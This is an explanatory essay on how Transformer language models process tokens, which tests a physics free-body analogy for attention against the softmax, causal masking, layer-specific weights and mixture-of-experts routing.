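# The Transformer as a single-token processor: the free-body analogy and how much attention mixes tokens

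## How a Transformer processes a sequence of tokens

The Transformer is a type of neural network used in most large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, with an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to write the translation. Later language models kept only the decoder, and *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) still describes this decoder-only form as the architecture behind modern large language models. Given a text, such a model computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one entry, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

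Inside the model, each word of the text has its own list of numbers. Most steps change each list independently of the others. Only one kind of step, attention, combines numbers from different lists.

*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) follows the text "The quick brown fox" through GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but its layout is close enough to that of newer models that *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a GPT-2-like model as its reference case.

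### From words to vectors

The first step splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it represents "The quick brown fox" as four tokens. A token's position is its place in the sequence, so "brown" is at position 3.

Each token in the vocabulary has a row of 768 numbers in a large table called the embedding matrix. The model learned these numbers in training, and the row is a vector called the token's embedding. A token has the same embedding in every context. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". The word "it" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but starts with the same embedding in both.

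The model also needs information about token order, because the basic attention formula doesn't account for order or distance. GPT-2 has a second table with a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions, and adds the matching vector to each token's embedding. Vaswani and colleagues instead added values from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies, and found that learned position vectors worked about equally well. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which builds the distance between two positions into the attention step.

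For the example text, the model now holds four vectors, $x_1$ to $x_4$, of 768 numbers each. Every later step computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. The running total at each position is therefore the original embedding plus everything the steps so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the last ones, because the model is trained to predict the next token.

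### One layer in two lines

GPT-2 passes the vectors through 12 layers, and GPT-3, its much larger successor, has 96. The layers share a design but each has its own learned numbers. One layer does the following at every position $i$:

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$$

$$x_i' = y_i + \mathrm{FFN}(y_i)$$

The first line is the attention step. The vector $x_i$ enters the layer at position $i$, and $y_i$ is that vector after attention has added to it. The index $h$ runs over the attention heads, which run in parallel and each have their own learned numbers; GPT-2 has 12 per layer. The index $j$ runs over the positions that position $i$ can receive information from, which are $i$ itself and all earlier ones. The attention weight $a^h_{ij}$ is the share of attention, between 0 and 1, that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$.

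$W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ are matrices, grids of learned numbers that turn one vector into another. In GPT-2, $W_V^h$ turns the 768 numbers of $x_j$ into 64, and the result $W_V^h x_j$ is the value vector, which position $j$ offers for copying. $W_O^h$ turns 64 numbers back into 768, so that the result fits into the residual stream. A single head can therefore carry only a 64-number extract of another position's vector. (The index $h$ drops out below wherever only one head matters.)

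Vaswani and colleagues wrote this step differently, concatenating the heads' outputs and multiplying the result by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this equals a sum in which each head has its own $W_O^h$, and the sum has since become the usual notation in research on the inner workings of language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in this notation, and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses nearly the same formula.

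The second line is the feed-forward network, written FFN. It multiplies $y_i$ by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. In GPT-2, the first matrix expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, and the second returns it to 768. The output $x_i'$ enters the next layer as its $x_i$. Vaswani and colleagues describe the network as working on each position "separately and identically". For example, "quick" and "fox" go through the same two matrices, and neither result depends on the other word's vector in that step. In each GPT-2 layer, the feed-forward matrices contain about 4.7 million learned numbers and the attention matrices about 2.4 million, so Taylor's claim that feed-forward networks hold the vast majority of a Transformer's learned numbers is a little strong for GPT-2.

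The two lines leave out normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range. Before each step the model copies the vector, subtracts the mean of its 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Some models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction. In the notation above, the $x_j$ under the sum and the $y_i$ inside the brackets are normalised copies, while the $x_i$ and $y_i$ at the start of each line are the originals. The 2017 design normalised after each step, but Ferrando and colleagues report that modern models consistently normalise before it. Either way, normalisation at each position uses only the numbers at that position.

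### How scores become attention weights

The attention weights are not among the learned numbers. The model computes them afresh for every text, from the vectors themselves. Each head has two more matrices for this purpose, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The first gives a query at the position that reads, $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and the second gives a key at each position that it might read from, $k_j = W_K x_j$. In GPT-2 both have 64 numbers. The score for the pair is their dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

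$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Vaswani and colleagues explain the division with a short calculation. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores. They suspected that very large scores would leave almost no signal during training about how to adjust them. For vectors with 64 entries, the divisor is $\sqrt{64} = 8$.

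A function called the softmax then turns the scores into shares. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose one head at "fox" has scores of 0 for "The", 1 for "quick", 2 for "brown" and 1 for "fox" itself (the numbers are invented). The exponentials are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 13.83, so the attention weights are 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20. The head multiplies the four value vectors by these weights, sums them, applies $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at "fox". If the score for "brown" rose to 3 and the other scores stayed the same, its weight would rise to 0.76, and the other three would fall to 0.04, 0.10 and 0.10, because the weights always sum to 1.

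$W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how much a head reads from each position, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies. Having many heads lets the model read from several places for different purposes at once, where a single head would have to blend everything into one average. For the chicken sentence, Jurafsky and Martin sketch a case in which the attention weights from "it" are high for both "chicken" and "road", because at that point in the sentence "it" could still refer to either.

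### Predictions, the causal mask and stored keys and values

After the last layer, the model normalises each vector once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position, so the vector at "The" gives a prediction for the second word, the vector at "quick" for the third, and the vector at "fox" for a word that is not yet in the input.

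In training, all of these predictions count, so a text of a thousand tokens gives the model nearly a thousand exercises in a single pass. This would fail if "quick" could read from "brown", because the answer would then be part of the question. The causal mask prevents it. The model sets the score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ is greater than $i$, and the softmax turns minus infinity into a share of exactly 0. The limit $j \le i$ under the sum expresses the same rule. For the example text, the full table of one head's attention weights, its attention pattern, could look like this (again with invented numbers):

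| Position that reads | The | quick | brown | fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| quick | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| brown | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |
| fox | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The first token has nothing to read but itself, so its share is always 1.

The mask lets the model reuse earlier computation when it generates text. Suppose the program picks "jumps" as the fifth token. The vectors at positions 1 to 4 stay the same in every layer because those positions cannot read from position 5. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the keys and values of past tokens therefore never change, so the model can store and reuse them. Engineers call this store the KV cache. The model first reads the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. It then processes one new token at a time. In each head, it computes the token's query, key and value, compares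 the query with all the keys, and adds the new key and value to the cache. The model can discard old queries because no later position uses them.

A new token can access earlier tokens only through their stored keys and values, which take up memory. In GPT-2, each token adds 768 numbers for keys and 768 for values in each of 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers in all, so the memory needed grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Cartridges* (2025) points out that when the prompt consists mostly of a long collection of documents, the stored keys and values in effect serve as the model's representation of that collection.

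### Where the index j appears

In the two-line layer, $j$ occurs only in the attention line, on the attention weight $a_{ij}$ and the vector $x_j$. The feed-forward line, normalisation and the final prediction use only $i$. Rigollet (2026), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, writes the layer in the same two lines and also notes that the tokens interact in the attention step and not in the feed-forward step. Mixing, the transfer of information from one position's vector to another's, therefore has to go through the sum over $j$. The $j = i$ term of that sum is not mixing. In the invented example, "fox" gives a fifth of its attention to itself.

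Without the terms in which $j$ differs from $i$, the model's prediction after "The quick brown fox" could depend only on the word "fox" and its position as the fourth word. Elhage and colleagues consider a simpler case, a Transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the current token's embedding. At best, it can learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

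The steps that compare and combine positions can be a small part of the arithmetic. *Transformers for software engineers*, on the blog Made of Bugs, counts the multiplications in one attention head of GPT-3, whose vectors have 12,288 numbers, for a text of 2,048 tokens. Most of the multiplications come from the four matrices, which work on one position at a time. Multiplying queries by keys and attention weights by value vectors makes up about 8 per cent of the total, or less than 3 per cent for a whole layer, which includes the feed-forward network. This share grows with the length of the text. For a model of this size it would pass one half at around 74,000 tokens, a length well within the range of current models. The number of multiplications is a poor guide to how much information moves between positions, since copying one decisive word takes very little arithmetic.

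In June 2023, Jason Lu and Qingzhen Guo compared the split between the two lines to a free-body diagram. OpenStax's *Drawing Free-Body Diagrams* teaches that in mechanics, such a diagram shows one body alone, with an arrow for each external force on it. If two blocks push against each other, each gets its own diagram, in which the other block appears only as a force.

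## The argument that a Transformer handles one token at a time

Lu and Guo (2023), in *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer*, describe the Transformer as a "single-token processor". Both hold doctorates in physics, and their argument starts from what a student does with a free-body diagram. The student adds up the forces $F_{ij}$ that the other bodies exert on body $i$ and applies Newton's second law, in which $m_i$ is the body's mass and $a_i$ its acceleration:

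$$F_i = \sum_j F_{ij} = m_i a_i$$

The student can then repeat the procedure for the next body, using the same law. On this view, a Transformer does the same with tokens. Each token passes through an identical network, and the other tokens matter only through their effect on the one under study.

### From one force to many

Lu and Guo first consider attention without any learned matrices, where each token's vector serves as its own query, key and value. Similar vectors get high scores, so adding the output tilts each vector towards the words around it. Their example is "server", which means a machine in a text about computers and a person in one about restaurants. The surrounding words pull its embedding towards one meaning or the other. They liken this to gravity, which draws the stars of a galaxy towards a common centre.

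A single pull of this sort can't handle grammar. In "He left 3 episodes there", the episodes are things that someone left behind. In "He left 3 episodes ago", they measure time, and only the last word settles which. Physics suggests a way out. Gravity depends only on mass and the electrostatic force only on charge, so each force responds to one property of a body and ignores the rest. In a Transformer, the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ project the vectors into smaller spaces, where a head can respond to one property, such as whether a word expresses a length of time. Each head then corresponds to a different force, and training determines which forces the model has. (The example needs an encoder, in which "episodes" can read from later words. In a decoder-only model the causal mask prevents that, and the information has to come together at "there" or "ago" instead.)

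In the notation of the two-line layer, the comparison comes out as follows:

| In mechanics | In a Transformer |
|---|---|
| The body under study | The vector $x_i$ at one position, which supplies the query |
| The other bodies | The vectors $x_j$ at other positions, which supply keys and values |
| A kind of force, such as gravity | An attention head |
| The force from one body | $a^h_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V^h\, x_j$ |
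| The net force | The sum of these terms over all heads and positions |
| The law of motion | The learned weights, which are the same at every position |

Lu and Guo write $V = K$ for the bodies that act. They mean that keys and values come from the same vectors, since their full formula still has a separate matrix for each. The acting bodies can come from a different text than the query. When a translation model writes English, for example, the query can come from an English token and the keys and values from the Portuguese source.

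The argument is at its strongest when it rests on the net force. Call the sum in the table $s_i$, the shift at position $i$. The whole layer is then

$$x_i' = g(x_i + s_i), \qquad g(y) = y + \mathrm{FFN}(y)$$

In this layer, the other tokens affect position $i$ only through $s_i$, which in GPT-2 is a single vector of 768 numbers. So $x_i$ and $s_i$ are enough to compute the layer's output at position $i$. This is exact, whether or not $s_i$ behaves like a sum of physical forces.

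The paper states that the influence of other tokens enters "solely through the attention and feedforward layers", but the feed-forward network reads only one position (Vaswani et al., 2017). The error may come from a later passage, in which a "feedforward layer" combines the outputs of the heads into the final shift. In the standard design, the matrices $W_O$ combine these outputs, also one position at a time. Correcting the error helps the analogy because it leaves attention as the only source of forces.

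### What follows from sharing the weights

A recurrent network, the main type of language model before the Transformer, computes its state at each token from its state at the previous one, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential steps. In a Transformer, a layer's output at position $i$ depends only on vectors computed before that layer begins. A computer can therefore process all positions in a layer at once, and GPT-2 processes a training text of 1,000 tokens in 12 sequential steps, one per layer. This works only for text that already exists, because during generation each new token can be computed only after the one before it.

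Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that working in rounds has a drawback. A head in layer 3 can read other positions only as they stand at layer 3. If the model computes something useful at an earlier position in layer 8, layer 3 at a later position can't use it, and the model may have to compute the same thing twice.

Parallel training also doesn't show how strongly tokens affect each other. It could run in the same rounds even if every attention step overwrote each vector with material from elsewhere in the text. Lu and Guo's phrase "quasi-independent treatment of tokens" fits the schedule of the computation, but that doesn't establish whether it also fits the flow of information.

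Sharing weights also lets the network handle texts of different lengths. A head's attention pattern grows with the text, but the model computes it afresh each time, and the dimensions of the layer's learned matrices don't depend on the number of tokens. The same 7.1 million or so learned numbers in a GPT-2 layer work for a text of four tokens or a thousand. Similarly, any number of forces on a body add up to one combined force. GPT-2's table of position vectors does limit text length, because it stops at 1,024 positions. Vaswani and colleagues chose sine and cosine waves partly because a formula gives a vector for any position, which they thought might help a model with texts longer than any in its training. The weights alone don't guarantee good predictions at such lengths.

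The same equation also applies to every token, so two positions can end up different only if the equation receives different inputs. Consider "the dog bit the man" in an encoder with no mask and no position information. Both copies of "the" start with the same embedding. They produce the same query, compare it with the same keys, receive the same shift and go through the same feed-forward network, so they enter the second layer identical and, by the same reasoning, leave the last layer identical. The encoder would also give each word the same vector in "the man bit the dog". Without a mask, word order has to enter through the vectors, which is the reason Lu and Guo give for adding position information to the embeddings. A causal mask also supplies some information about word order, because the later "the" can read from more positions.

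### What the paper tested

Most of the paper reports experiments on a small translation model. Lu and Guo started from Google's tutorial code and trained a Transformer on about 52,000 pairs of Portuguese and English sentences. Its encoder and decoder have 4 layers each, with 8 heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers.

To find out how the model represents position, they ran 1,000 random sentences through the encoder, averaged the output vectors at each position, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The position vectors that enter the model vary along many directions, and a two-dimensional plot of them looks like an arch. The averaged encoder outputs varied mainly along three directions and followed a helix from the first position to the last. They also found a helix in the second layer of the decoder, which explains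 the paper's title.

They also looked for parts of speech by subtracting the position averages from the vectors of individual Portuguese words and grouping the results by similarity. Nouns and adjectives each formed a cluster, and verbs shared one with function words such as pronouns and prepositions. The clusters were sharper after the encoder than in the raw embeddings, and a further round of grouping could separate the verbs from the function words only after the encoder.

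None of this tests the free-body analogy. The paper averages over 1,000 unrelated sentences to remove the influence of any particular neighbour, so the helix can't show how tokens act on one another. The sharper clusters could reflect interaction, and the paper attributes them to self-attention. But each encoder layer also contains a feed-forward network, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

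Lu and Guo give one of their results a physical interpretation. The vectors spread over a range of about −6 to 6 before the encoder and −1 to 1 after it, which they attribute to the "gravitational pull" of the sentence. A simpler explanation is normalisation, which is the last operation of every encoder layer in the 2017 design and resets the scale of each vector regardless of what attention has done. A test of the analogy would have to change or remove some tokens and measure the effect on the others.

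The decoder results fit the phrase "single-token processor" less well. The English words clustered poorly at first. They grouped best in the middle of the decoder, with each vector labelled by the current token. Near the end, clusters appeared only when the analysis used pairs of the current and next tokens. Lu and Guo conclude that a vector's meaning drifts from the current token to the next one through the layers. Their evidence is indirect, but the conclusion agrees with the textbook account by Jurafsky and Martin. A body in a free-body diagram stays the same while forces act on it, whereas the vector that starts by representing "fox" ends as a prediction of the next token. It is therefore more accurate to say that the network handles one position at a time.

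### People in a line and information on the move

Other descriptions stress different parts of the same equation. In one, a decoder-only model is a line of people, each holding a word and trying to guess the word of the person in front. In each round, everyone can shout questions to all the people behind them but not to those in front, which corresponds to the causal mask. The questions are queries, keys determine who answers, and values are the answers. Between rounds, each person thinks alone, just as the feed-forward network is applied to each position separately. GPT-2 has 12 rounds with 12 questions each. Because all positions share a head's weights, everyone asks the same type of question at the same time, though the details depend on what each person already knows.

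*Some intuitions about transformers*, a blog post by Arora, describes attention as moving information and feed-forward networks as processing the information that arrives. One head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 copies information about each token to the next position. A head in a later layer can then get information about two neighbouring words from a single position. Arora also notes that a model with 12 layers has only 12 chances to move information, however many heads it has. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) compares the model to a network of connected nodes that exchange messages. It also describes a shared pipeline for all tokens followed by an independent step for each.

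Elhage and colleagues made the division between movement and processing precise, even within a single head. Put the vectors of a text into a table $X$ with one row per position, and let $A$ be the head's attention pattern. Before addition to the residual stream, the head's output is

$$H = A\,X\,M, \qquad M = (W_O W_V)^{\top}$$

Multiplying by $M$ on the right changes each row separately, while multiplying by $A$ on the left only combines rows. The order makes no difference, because $(AX)M = A(XM)$. Once the model has computed the attention pattern, all the mixing in a head happens through $A$, and the rest of the head works on one position at a time. This supports the free-body argument. But the same researchers also believe that the residual stream at a position often has part of its space reserved for information about other tokens. If so, the vector at that position becomes a mixture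 of information from more and more tokens as it moves through the network.

Beckmann and Queloz come closest to Lu and Guo's wording. They adopt a "single-token, sequential perspective" to explain language models to philosophers, because the model applies the same operations to every token. This perspective works well for teaching, but they also report strong evidence that a model usually recalls a fact at the position of its subject. In a question about the Golden Gate Bridge, the model would typically recall "San Francisco" at the bridge's position, and attention can then carry it to later positions. A reader who followed only the last token would see the answer arrive there but miss the earlier recall.

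### A Transformer without attention

Taken literally, "single-token processor" would mean that the network could do its work on each token alone. A simple way to test this reading is to delete attention. One can drop the attention step altogether, or replace $A$ with the identity matrix, so that each position reads only itself. Either way, the prediction can depend only on the current token $t_i$ and its position $i$, however many layers the model has:

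$$P(\text{next token}) = G(t_i,\, i)$$

for some function $G$. The feed-forward networks can make $G$ very elaborate, but they can't recover words that never reached the position. The best that training could achieve is to match how often each token follows $t_i$ at that place in a text. Since position should matter little after the first few words, this amounts to a table of two-word statistics.

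With GPT-2's vocabulary, a full table would have about 2.5 billion entries, one for each ordered pair of tokens. At GPT-2's size, the zero-layer model of Elhage and colleagues would represent each token with only 768 numbers, so it could only approximate the table. Adding twelve feed-forward networks might improve the approximation. The model would still make the same prediction after "Golden Gate Bridge" as after "Brooklyn Bridge" if "Bridge" stood at the same position in both texts, because it would use only the last token and its position.

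A single attention layer lets a model use earlier tokens as well as the current one to predict the next. Elhage and colleagues described models with one attention layer and no feed-forward networks as a table of two-word statistics plus a large set of patterns that link an earlier token, the current token and the next. For instance, an earlier "violin" and a current "the" could together raise the score of "orchestra". Two-word statistics remain in larger models, because every Transformer has a direct path from the embedding to the prediction that bypasses all the layers, and this path can affect only those statistics.

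Lu and Guo don't hold the literal view, since forces are central to their free-body analogy. But they also write that each token passes through the network "nearly independently", which is a claim about how much tokens affect each other. The layer equation can't support that claim, because it holds for a shift $s_i$ of any size. Only measurements of mixing in trained models can show how large the shifts are and how much they matter.

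### When tokens go through different networks

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. This lets a model have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that selects 16 of 896 experts and activates 104 billion parameters for each token.

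Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, reduced the design to one expert per token. The router multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a score for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into shares $p_e$. The expert with the largest share processes the token, and the layer multiplies the result by that share:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(y_i) = p_e(y_i)\, E_e(y_i), \qquad e = \text{the expert with the largest share for } y_i$$

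Only $y_i$ appears in this formula, so other tokens can affect the route only through what attention has already added to $y_i$. "Quick" and "fox" may go through different matrices, but the same router chooses for both from the same set of experts, and two equal vectors would take the same route. The law is still the same for every token, but it now contains a branch. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives a formula of this type, with several experts per token, as the standard form.

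In some models even that influence is small or absent. In the first few layers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed rule assigns experts based on the token's number in the vocabulary, so a given token always goes to the same experts. *OpenMoE* (2024) found similar behaviour in a model with a learned router, where the token "ed" went to the same few experts almost regardless of the word it ended. An early DeepSeek model behaved the same way, but Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, did not.

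The exception comes from limits on capacity. Experts often sit on different chips, and hardware works best when each gets a similar load. Fedus and colleagues therefore gave every expert a fixed number of places:

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{\text{number of experts}} \times \text{capacity factor}$$

A batch is the set of inputs that the computer processes together. With 1,000 tokens in a batch, 10 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 125 places. If 140 tokens are assigned to the same expert, 15 of them don't fit. They skip the feed-forward step, and their vectors continue unchanged to the next layer. Whether an expert processes a token therefore depends on which other tokens are assigned to it, and this influence bypasses attention. It can come from an unrelated input. In the image models of *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021),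 tokens from all the images in a batch share the same limited places.

Fedus and colleagues typically saw fewer than 1 per cent of tokens dropped. The share can be much larger on text unlike the training data. *OpenMoE* reports few dropped tokens on ordinary training text but many on multilingual text and instructions, mostly late in the sequence, after earlier tokens had filled the experts. Its developers suspected that this hurt their chatbot in longer conversations, where its score fell from 4.69 on the first turn to 3.26 on the second. That evidence is weak, because TinyLLaMA, a comparison model without experts, fell slightly further, from 4.08 to 2.54.

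In a different scheme, expert choice, each expert processes the tokens that score highest for it. This balances the load perfectly, but whether an expert processes a token then depends on the scores of later tokens, which breaks the rule that information flows only forwards. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports an abnormal drop of about 10 per cent in training error under expert choice, a sign that information about the words to be predicted was leaking into the model. That information isn't available when a model generates text. *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024), which uses a similar selection to decide which tokens skip a layer, avoids the dependence on later tokens with a small predictor that estimates from one token's vector whether the token would be selected. The predictor quickly reached 99 per cent accuracy. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive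 Language Modeling* (2026) instead compares each token's score with a stored cutoff, so the decision again depends on one position.

Expert choice never replaced the standard router in decoder-only language models, according to Li, and Mixtral and the early DeepSeek model process every token however uneven the load. A much smaller effect comes from common software for large matrix multiplications, which can add the same numbers in a different order depending on the batch and so change the rounding. *DeepSeek-V4* describes custom routines that keep a token's output identical to the last bit wherever the token sits in the batch.

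## Where attention differs from forces between bodies

Apart from the side effects of expert capacity and rounding, tokens affect each other only through attention, so the free-body analogy depends on how closely attention resembles a force. Lu and Guo describe attention in terms of "two-body forces", which depend only on the two bodies involved. OpenStax's *Coulomb's Law* explains that the forces from separate electric charges can therefore be calculated one at a time and added together, which is called the principle of superposition.

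### How the softmax breaks superposition

An attention score depends only on the two tokens involved. The softmax then divides by a total over every token the head reads, so the weight on one token's contribution also depends on the other tokens.

Suppose a head reads two tokens, A and B, whose values are single numbers rather than vectors, and ignore the weight it gives the receiving token itself. A has a score of 0 and a value of 4, and B has a score of $\ln 3$ and a value of 0. The exponentials of the scores are 1 and 3, so the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the output is $\tfrac14 \times 4 = 1$. Adding a token C with a score of $\ln 4$ and a value of 0 makes the exponentials 1, 3 and 4 and the weights 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2, so the output falls to 0.5. C halves A's contribution without changing A or the receiving token, whereas adding a planet to the solar system doesn't weaken the sun's pull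 at a given distance.

| Tokens that the head reads | Weight of A | A's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| A and B | 1/4 | 1 |
| A and C | 1/5 | 0.8 |
| A, B and C | 1/8 | 0.5 |

Under superposition, A would contribute the same amount in every row.

If a new token takes a share $p$ of the attention, every other weight is multiplied by $1 - p$. When a head reads 1,000 tokens with equal scores, adding another token with the same score lowers each weight by about 0.1 per cent. But if the new token's score is 6.9 higher than the rest, it takes half of the attention, because $e^{6.9}$ is about 1,000. Treating attention as a two-body force is therefore a good approximation only when no single token takes much of the attention, which excludes heads that concentrate on one or two tokens.

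Some theoretical work removes the problem by changing the formula. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary attention alongside a version that divides by the number of tokens instead of the softmax total. In that version, each contribution depends on only two tokens if the text length is fixed. *Minimax Rates for Learning Pairwise Interactions in Attention-Style Models* (2025) gets a purely pairwise model by treating the softmax total as a constant, which it describes as a standard simplification. This makes the mathematics easier but leaves out the effect in the table.

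A language model can also work without the softmax total. In *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues present a model with linear attention, in which an earlier token's contribution depends on that token, the current one and the distance between them. A normalisation step then rescales the sum. The model performs about as well as GPT-2-style Transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Kosowski and colleagues describe it as a system of interacting particles, but the particles are the model's neurons, not its tokens, which arrive one per time step.

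In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) made the most direct attempt to find two-body behaviour in a trained model with ordinary attention. They treated the score between two tokens in GPT-2 like the energy between two magnetic spins. For each of the model's 144 heads, they calculated how strongly the head's output favoured a correct answer over a wrong one on 20 prompts, and compared this with the whole model's preference. The head with the strongest correlation, about −0.70, tended to push against the model's preference.

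This is weak evidence. If all 144 heads were unrelated to the model's preference, the most strongly correlated one would still reach a correlation this strong about one time in ten. On a test prompt, removing that head barely changed the model's preference (from −0.85 to −0.88), while removing a comparison head with a low correlation changed it to −1.72. The study also can't show that superposition holds, because it calculates each head's output with ordinary softmax weights. Bhattacharjee and Lee themselves propose adding three-body terms.

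A defender of the analogy can reply that physics also has forces that don't add up pair by pair. Fruchart and Vitelli (2026), in *Nonreciprocal many-body physics*, list several systems with such forces, including plasmas, grains levitated by sound and atoms in solid materials, and write a single total force on each particle from all the others. A free-body diagram works with such a total, and the shift $s_i$ plays the same role in a Transformer. The analogy loses only the independence of the separate arrows. One can still draw an arrow for each token's contribution, but its length may change when another token joins or leaves.

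### Influence without reaction

By Newton's third law, if body $j$ pushes body $i$, then $i$ pushes back equally hard:

$$F_{j \to i} = -F_{i \to j}$$

Under the causal mask, an earlier token can influence a later one, but the later one can't influence it in return. In the invented attention pattern for "The quick brown fox", "fox" gives 0.20 of its attention to "quick", but "quick" gives none to "fox". Fruchart and Vitelli call this type of influence unidirectional and regard it as the strongest form of asymmetry, because rescaling can't make the two directions equal.

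An encoder has no causal mask, so two tokens can influence each other, but their influences still don't obey Newton's third law. The score for "fox" reading "quick" combines the query of "fox" with the key of "quick", while the reverse score combines the query of "quick" with the key of "fox". The softmax also normalizes each position's scores separately. Even if two tokens gave each other equal weights, the resulting shifts need not be equal and opposite.

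Newton's third law is equivalent to the conservation of momentum, in which any momentum one body gains is lost by the other. Attention conserves nothing in this way because it copies information. "Quick" loses nothing when "fox" attends to it, and a thousand later positions could copy the same information.

Physics again provides a partial defence of the analogy. When particles interact through a surrounding medium or field, the forces between them often break the third law, and Fruchart and Vitelli call such cases "the rule rather than the exception". For example, two moving electric charges can exert unequal forces on each other because the electromagnetic field takes up some of the momentum. Total momentum, including the field's, is still conserved, but a Transformer has no counterpart to the field. The third law also matters little when drawing a single free-body diagram. OpenStax tells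 students to leave out the forces that a body exerts on its surroundings, so the diagram for "fox" would look the same whether or not "fox" exerted a reaction on "quick".

One-way influence makes the calculation easier. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) studies a continuous model of causal attention in which the equation for token $i$ contains only tokens 1 to $i$, so one can solve for the first token alone, then for the second given the first, and so on. This doesn't work for two stars orbiting each other, because each star's path depends on the other's.

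### Steps instead of accelerations

A force changes a body's velocity, and the body keeps moving after the force stops. Attention instead adds its shift directly to the token's vector. If one layer adds a shift and the later layers add nothing, the vector stays where that layer left it, because the residual stream has no velocity.

Lu and Guo use Newton's second law, $F = ma$, which is therefore the wrong equation of motion. A better match is a small bead in a very thick liquid, where drag stops the bead almost as soon as the force ends. Its velocity $v$ is then proportional to the force, with a constant $\gamma$ for the strength of the drag:

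$$F = \gamma v$$

If each layer counts as one step in time, attention sets a vector's velocity rather than its acceleration. Continuous particle models of attention, such as the one in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024), also use equations without acceleration. The free-body diagram doesn't have to change, because it shows only the forces, whether they set velocity or acceleration.

The length of a vector in the residual stream is a loose counterpart to mass, since a long vector is harder to deflect, as a heavy body is. Each step reads a normalised copy of the vector, so the vector's direction matters much more than its length. A shift of length 1 at a right angle to the vector turns it by 45 degrees if the vector has length 1, but by less than 6 degrees if it has length 10.

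A token's vector can also change without influence from other tokens, because the feed-forward network acts on it in every layer. Chang (2026), in *From Embeddings to Dyson Series*, compares this network to a local potential, which pushes each particle according to its own state. In a free-body diagram, the network would appear as an external force in addition to those from the other tokens.

### A different law in every layer

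The law of gravity doesn't change over time, but each layer of a Transformer has its own weights. If each attention head is a kind of force, as Lu and Guo suggest, GPT-2 has 144 kinds, and each acts in only one of the 12 layers.

Chang faces the same problem when he compares a Transformer to a quantum system that evolves under a fixed operator. He notes that the comparison is precise only for models that reuse the same weights in every layer, such as the Universal Transformer. For a standard Transformer, he describes depth as a time axis along which the interaction changes.

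A particle accelerator is a better physical comparison. A particle in it passes through a series of magnets with different fields. At each magnet, a physicist can draw the forces on the particle and calculate its path, and every particle that passes through the same magnet obeys the same rule. The free-body method needs nothing more, but it takes more work when no single law covers every step. An astronomer can use the law of gravity for a whole orbit, whereas someone who has worked out what layer 3 of GPT-2 does still has to study layer 4 from the beginning.

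### What a value vector carries

In mechanics, a force has only a size and a direction, whereas a value vector carries content that later layers can use. In an example from Chang, attention adds information from "account" and "money" to the vector at "bank", so later layers could treat the word as a financial institution.

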